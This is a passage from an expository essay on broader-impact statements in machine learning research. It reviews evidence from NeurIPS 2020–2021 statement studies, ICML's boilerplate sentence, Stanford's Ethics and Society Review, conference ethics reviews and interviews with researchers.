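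Error rates that might be acceptable for sorting shoe reviews may also be too high for detecting suicidal intent. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 100,000 messages express suicidal intent, and that the classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones (0.05 × 99,900), so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be right.

Even if the original developers never thought of suicide prevention, they could have reported which kinds of text they had tested and warned against using the classifier where a mistake could endanger someone. Boyarskaya and colleagues add that a list of approved uses also has a weakness, because an application the developers consider safe may still serve some people badly.

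Boyarskaya and colleagues fear that checklists can narrow authors' imagination. Checklists tend to be general and often ignore differences between technologies, uses and the people affected. They also reflect their writers' assumptions, usually unstated, and so influence which harms authors look for and how they measure them. An author could consider every example that NeurIPS gave with its 2021 checklist and never think of a missed cry for help. The three factors used above are also a kind of checklist, but they are less restrictive because authors use them to examine a situation without being given a list of harms in advance.

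Even with better questions, authors will miss harms that depend on how millions of people come to use a product. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote David Collingridge's principle, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can predict its social consequences, but slow and expensive to change once those consequences are clear. They therefore want researchers to consult domain experts and the people affected, both during design and when responding to problems later. A statement written once, at publication, can only be part of that process.

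In *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too*, Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues (2023) argued that specialists in AI ethics should also write impact statements. They criticised their own community for assuming that work on fairness or transparency must be beneficial. A fairness method can, for example, lend respectability to a system that nobody should build. They proposed that such papers discuss the researchers' background and viewpoint, ethical concerns during the research, the limitations of the methods, and possible harms after publication. They recommended the 2020 guide for beginners and advised researchers to list harms before thinking about remedies, since people tend to dwell on problems they know how to fix. In an impact statement on their own proposal, they warned that so many requirements could overwhelm researchers and put them off engaging seriously, and said the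 statements would not solve every problem.

### Moving the question to the start

Most of these remedies still have authors write the statement at the end of the project. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined how much authors change at that stage. It followed papers that reviewers at another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, had flagged for ethical concerns and that were then rejected or withdrawn. Of the 446 papers for which it found later public versions, 217 showed no visible change in response to the concern and 153 had mainly changes in wording. Only 76, or 17%, had new methods or procedures that addressed the concern, such as obtaining consent or removing identifying details. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after rejection.

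This counts against the norm-building argument, since a norm should hold even when nobody enforces it. But Nishi and colleagues tracked flagged papers, not impact statements, and they could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. They also compared versions of the same project, whereas defenders mainly hope to influence later projects. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review ethics before the experiments are finished.

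Stanford University had already tried asking researchers about risks before funding their projects. Its Ethics and Society Review, described in *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), required applicants to a major AI funding programme to submit a statement of their project's risks to society. A panel from fields including philosophy, medicine and computer science read the proposals the programme wanted to fund, and the programme released no money until the review was complete. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers added a second part, in which applicants had to set out principles for reducing the risk and the design decisions that followed from them.

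In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked for further work on 16. It eventually supported all of them. One team wanted to detect stress at work, and an oppressive employer could use this detection for surveillance. After discussions with the panel, the team promised to explain its privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their research. In 26 of the 35 projects, the panel had raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned. But in interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change, though one of them was considering reorganising a whole project about buildings to centre on privacy. Six more expected the review to shape their work later. Another said it might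 have changed the design if the data had not already been collected.

These results are self-reported, and Bernstein and colleagues had no record of the researchers' attitudes beforehand. Some researchers had chosen the programme because of the review. One engineer described spending two hours thinking of bad ways to use the technology, so as not to be embarrassed in front of the panel. Many NeurIPS authors spent about as long on their statements, but the engineer expected experts to read the result and could still change the project.

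The review needs far more labour per project than a conference statement. Bernstein and colleagues thought that staff or junior researchers could roughly halve the faculty's workload by screening out low-risk proposals. Even then, a conference the size of NeurIPS could not copy the review directly and would depend on universities and funders to do most of the work.

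## What authors wrote, with and without the requirement

Critics predicted that authors would write empty statements, and defenders hoped that a compulsory exercise would become a norm. NeurIPS papers from 2020 and 2021 are a partial test of both ideas, because the conference required a statement in 2020 and only encouraged authors to discuss harms in 2021.

### Were the 2020 statements empty?

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings and counted how many authors had opted out. They counted any statement of more than 60 words as an attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They classed 185 papers, or 10%, as opt-outs. Some cases were unclear, such as authors who implied that the section did not apply and then mentioned real-world applications. The rate would be 7% if all the unclear cases counted as attempts and 11% if they all counted as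 opt-outs.

Authors opted out of writing a statement most often in the fields where the rules had invited them to. About 25% of theory papers and 24% of optimisation papers opted out, compared with 2% of applications papers and 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

The median statement was 138 words long, about one paragraph, and the shortest read only "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. This statement alone raised the average for the 35 papers on language processing from 223 words to 340. Computer vision papers averaged 166 words, slightly below the conference average, even though their field produces surveillance tools.

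Word counts are a weak measure of thought. A 40-word statement that names a group of patients for whom a diagnostic model fails can reflect more thought than 200 words of general remarks about AI. If Hullman is right about incentives, an author who has thought hard about a risk may still write little. Fluency in English may also affect length. Statements averaged 182 words in papers written entirely at US institutions and 135 in those from Chinese institutions. For some proofs, two words may be enough. The counts do show that most authors did not publish a thorough assessment, because one would not fit into 138 words.

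Ashurst and colleagues also tested whether authors emphasized benefits. They counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", excluding negated uses, and found an average of 4.6 positive and 3.6 negative terms per statement. About 80% of statements contained at least one negative term. They acknowledge that the test is crude. It does not count words like "healthcare", which probably indicates a benefit, or "surveillance", which probably indicates a harm. The results suggest a moderate lean towards benefits, less than the critics might have expected.

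### What the statements discussed

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements from the same proceedings and sorted the passages by theme. A statement could have several themes. With a sample of this size, the percentages could be off by about five points in either direction.

The most common theme was efficiency, in 30% of statements, followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Authors discussed the environment in 10% of statements, and labour, including the loss of jobs to automation, in 6%.

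Efficiency's top ranking is a weakness of the statements, because authors mostly treated it as a technical virtue. Some presented a faster method as a benefit without explaining who would gain from it, while others did explain the benefit, for example by pointing out that less computation uses less energy. The term "bias" was also ambiguous. One paper on removing noise from images warned that failures might cause biases in other systems, but did not specify whether this meant statistical errors or discrimination against people.

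The statements were often vague about who would be affected and when. In 64% of them, authors gave some indication of who might be affected, though sometimes only by naming a field such as healthcare. Only 10% mentioned when the effects might arrive, usually only to separate immediate effects from long-term ones. Some statements listed benefits and ended with a single caveat. In one paper on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, the authors conceded that their method, like any other of its kind, might have military uses.

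A few authors reported risks that an outsider might have missed, as defenders of the requirement had hoped. One team explained that scores for predicting traits from DNA are more accurate for people of European ancestry, because most of the underlying studies recruited them, and that using the scores could widen gaps in health. Another team had built a planning tool for community health workers. It could handle thousands of patients at once, and the team recognised that this might encourage health services to replace visits with automated calls, putting the workers out of a job.

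Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that authors had most likely written their statements near the end of the project, because the statements described impacts looking back on completed work. This alone is weak evidence, since almost any section of a finished paper reads that way. But the conclusion fits the timing of the rule, which NeurIPS announced when many projects were well advanced, and the survey in which most authors reported spending less than two hours on their statements.

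Jessica Hullman, who worked on this study, later wrote that many of the statements were "fairly vacuous" and used words such as privacy and fairness without engaging with existing research. But when a commenter took the study as proof that the statements had failed, she replied that it "didn't exactly conclude they didn't work". The evidence supports both points. Most authors wrote something, and many named a real concern, but few explained how their own method might lead to it.

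### After the requirement ended

Liu and colleagues wrote a program to find out how many authors still discussed impacts in 2021. It searched each accepted paper and its appendix for phrases such as "broader impact" and "negative impact", and extracted the text that followed. It found a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%. These discussions were similar in length to earlier ones, with a median of 113 words in the main text.

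Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 of these discussions. Although the organisers had asked only about harms, 36% of authors discussed benefits, and some discussed only benefits. About 8% wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact. Authors attributed the danger to malicious users in 14% of the statements, and to people applying the method outside the conditions it was designed for in 18%.

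Only 11% of the statements proposed a way to reduce a harm, and 2.2% described one that the authors had carried out. If the sample is representative, about 4% of all accepted papers proposed a mitigation (0.329 × 0.11) and fewer than 1% reported carrying one out. The proposals varied greatly in quality. One team, which planned to work with hospitals, listed specific settings that would make it harder to extract patients' data from a model. Another warned that its algorithm could help someone identify and discriminate against minorities, but only asked that nobody use it for harmful purposes.

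Many authors left the problem to someone else, urging practitioners to take care, deferring the question to future work, or arguing that their paper shared the problems of its subfield and added no new ones. That last argument may be true of each paper, but if every author in a subfield uses it, nobody deals with the problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that writing the statements could backfire, because authors who repeatedly write that the consequences are out of their hands may come to believe it.

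### Did a norm form?

The share of papers with a statement fell from 90% to 33% after NeurIPS stopped requiring them. Critics can point to this drop, which is what one would expect if authors had complied without conviction.

Defenders can instead compare 2021 with the years before the rule. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 of the most highly cited papers from NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. One paper discussed negative impacts, another mentioned them briefly, and the other 98 did not mention them. Compared with those results, 33% is a large increase.

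The three figures measure different things:

| Papers | What the organisers asked for | Where the researchers looked | Share with a discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential papers, 2008–09 and 2018–19 (Birhane and colleagues) | No impact statement | Abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion | 2%, negative impacts |
| All NeurIPS papers, 2020 (Ashurst and colleagues) | A separate section on positive and negative impacts | The required section | 90%, any attempt |
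| All NeurIPS papers, 2021 (Liu and colleagues) | A checklist answer about negative impacts | Whole paper and appendix, by key phrase | 33%, any discussion found |

Several features of the 2021 figure make the fall look steeper than it was. A keyword search misses papers that discuss harm in other words. Liu and colleagues checked for this by reading 12 of the 1,566 papers the program had not flagged, and found no missed discussions. But with a sample that small, there would be a 5% chance (0.78 to the power of 12) of finding none even if the program had missed a discussion in 22% of the unflagged papers. In that case, the true share of papers with such a discussion would be about 48%.

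The changes to the page limit and the question, described earlier, probably also reduced the number of statements. Some of the statements not written in 2021 would have described only benefits, and few people would miss them.

The comparison with earlier years also has problems. Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers, half of the years they covered were more than a decade old, and they did not read the appendices or the middle sections. Researchers were also paying more attention to the harms of AI by 2021, and some would have written about them without the requirement. Birhane and colleagues' findings also weaken Hecht and colleagues' complaint that researchers advertised only the benefits of their work, because 68% of the papers did not mention any societal need.

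Even if the true share was 48%, more than half of authors wrote nothing in 2021, so the critics are right that one compulsory year did not create a general habit. Defenders are probably right that authors discussed harms more than they used to. But the 33% does not show that a norm had formed, because the checklist still included a question about harms for every author.

### How authors responded to specific criticism

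Authors were more forthcoming when a reviewer raised a specific problem. Liu and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews from 2021. Reviewers recommended adding text in two thirds of them and removing something in only six. In about half of the reviews, they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 27% they asked for steps to reduce it.

Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and in every reply they accepted at least some of the advice. One team agreed to replace a data set of tiny images that its creators had withdrawn, which the team said it had used only because an earlier paper had. Another team at first disputed that it had ignored ethical issues, but promised to discuss surveillance and social robots. Authors also defended themselves, describing benefits of the work in 15 replies and limiting its intended uses in 12, for instance by saying that they did not want anyone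 to put the model into production.

These results suggest that a pointed question from an informed reader gets more out of authors than a general prompt does. But the sample is favourable, because the public reviews cover all the accepted papers that had an ethics review and only the few rejected ones whose authors agreed to publish theirs. Authors awaiting a decision also have good reason to be agreeable, and NeurIPS checked whether they had kept their promises only when it had made acceptance conditional on those promises. The study of rejected papers at another conference, described earlier, found that authors often dropped such concessions later.

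### ICML's ready-made sentence

In its 2023 guidelines, ICML followed the NeurIPS checklist and asked authors whether they had discussed negative impacts. NeurIPS kept its checklist, but ICML required a separate impact statement in its 2024 call for papers. The wording was very close to that of the 2020 NeurIPS rule, and, as under that rule, the statement did not count toward the page limit.

ICML also supplied two sentences of boilerplate that authors could copy verbatim when the implications of their work were already well established in machine learning. In them, authors state that the paper's goal is to advance the field and acknowledge many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Hullman found this slightly amusing because it sounded to her like what authors would be thinking even without an impact statement.

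ICML's boilerplate is more convenient than the NeurIPS opt-out but less informative. Authors who opted out in 2020 had to claim that their work was theoretical or had no particular application. An author who copies ICML's sentences acknowledges consequences without naming any, so a reader cannot tell whether the author considered them. ICML warned authors that the statement would be visible if someone later flagged the paper for ethics review. This gives authors a reason to discuss obvious risks, because a stock sentence looks careless once a reviewer has noticed a problem.

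ICML still requires the statement, except in position papers, which should explain their impact anyway. Its 2026 call for papers still excludes the statement from the page limit. ICML now also tells authors who use data sets containing copyrighted material to address the copyright issue in the statement.

There seems to be no published count of how many ICML papers use the boilerplate. One would be easy to produce, because the wording is fixed and accepted papers are public. But the total would not be very informative, since ICML allows the sentences for low-risk work. It would be more useful to know how often they appear in papers on subjects such as face recognition or voice cloning. At least one preprint, *Tool-Genesis* (2026), which is about AI agents that build their own software tools, has ICML's instructions to authors as its impact statement, with the sample sentences still in quotation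 marks.

### Checklist answers and interviews

Some recent NeurIPS checklist answers reuse the wording of the official guidance. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces the guidance from a trial at that year's conference. NeurIPS expected many papers to be foundational, but asked authors to point out any "direct path" to a harmful application. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), a theoretical paper, borrows that phrase in answering that its authors know of no "direct path" to a specific impact, good or bad, which may well be true.

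*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) answers "N/A", which under the 2024 guidance means that the work has no societal impact. Its explanation then describes a practical benefit, a way for practitioners to understand how they are training their models that takes fewer resources. It adds that the paper does not discuss misuse because the method is a tool for understanding neural networks. Two papers are too few to show how common such answers are. Outsiders can now check this in language processing, where organisers publish authors' completed checklists alongside accepted papers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

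Language models make these statements harder to interpret. ICML's 2024 rules allowed authors to use them as writing aids if they took full responsibility for the result. A chatbot can write a fluent statement in seconds, with plausible victims and remedies. The studies of 2020 and 2021 papers cover statements written before chatbots were in common use. Their measures, such as length and range of themes, would be even weaker evidence of an author's thinking today.

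Interviews show more directly what authors think. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities, nine of them in AI or related areas. All 20 said that researchers should consider unintended consequences throughout a project, but none did so unless something required it, such as a grant application, an ethics board or a conference statement. Ten said they did not spend enough time on the subject, and four said they spent none.

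Both sides of the debate can cite this finding. If researchers think about consequences only when someone makes them, dropping the requirement removes one of the few occasions when they do. But the interviewees also called impact statements "superficial". One compared them to a bandage on a deeper wound, and another said they make researchers think about consequences while writing a paper instead of while designing a study. The sample was small and limited to applied research, and people who agree to an interview about unintended consequences are unlikely to call the subject unimportant.

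Experience had influenced some of these researchers more than filling in forms had. Eighteen had seen unintended consequences of their own work, and 13 described how this had affected their later decisions. One changed research topic after strangers on Reddit, commenting on a video of a project, raised something the researcher had not thought of. Another described an adviser who turned down an idea early in the student's doctorate because it could have harmful uses, which is the kind of influence defenders of the requirement hope for.
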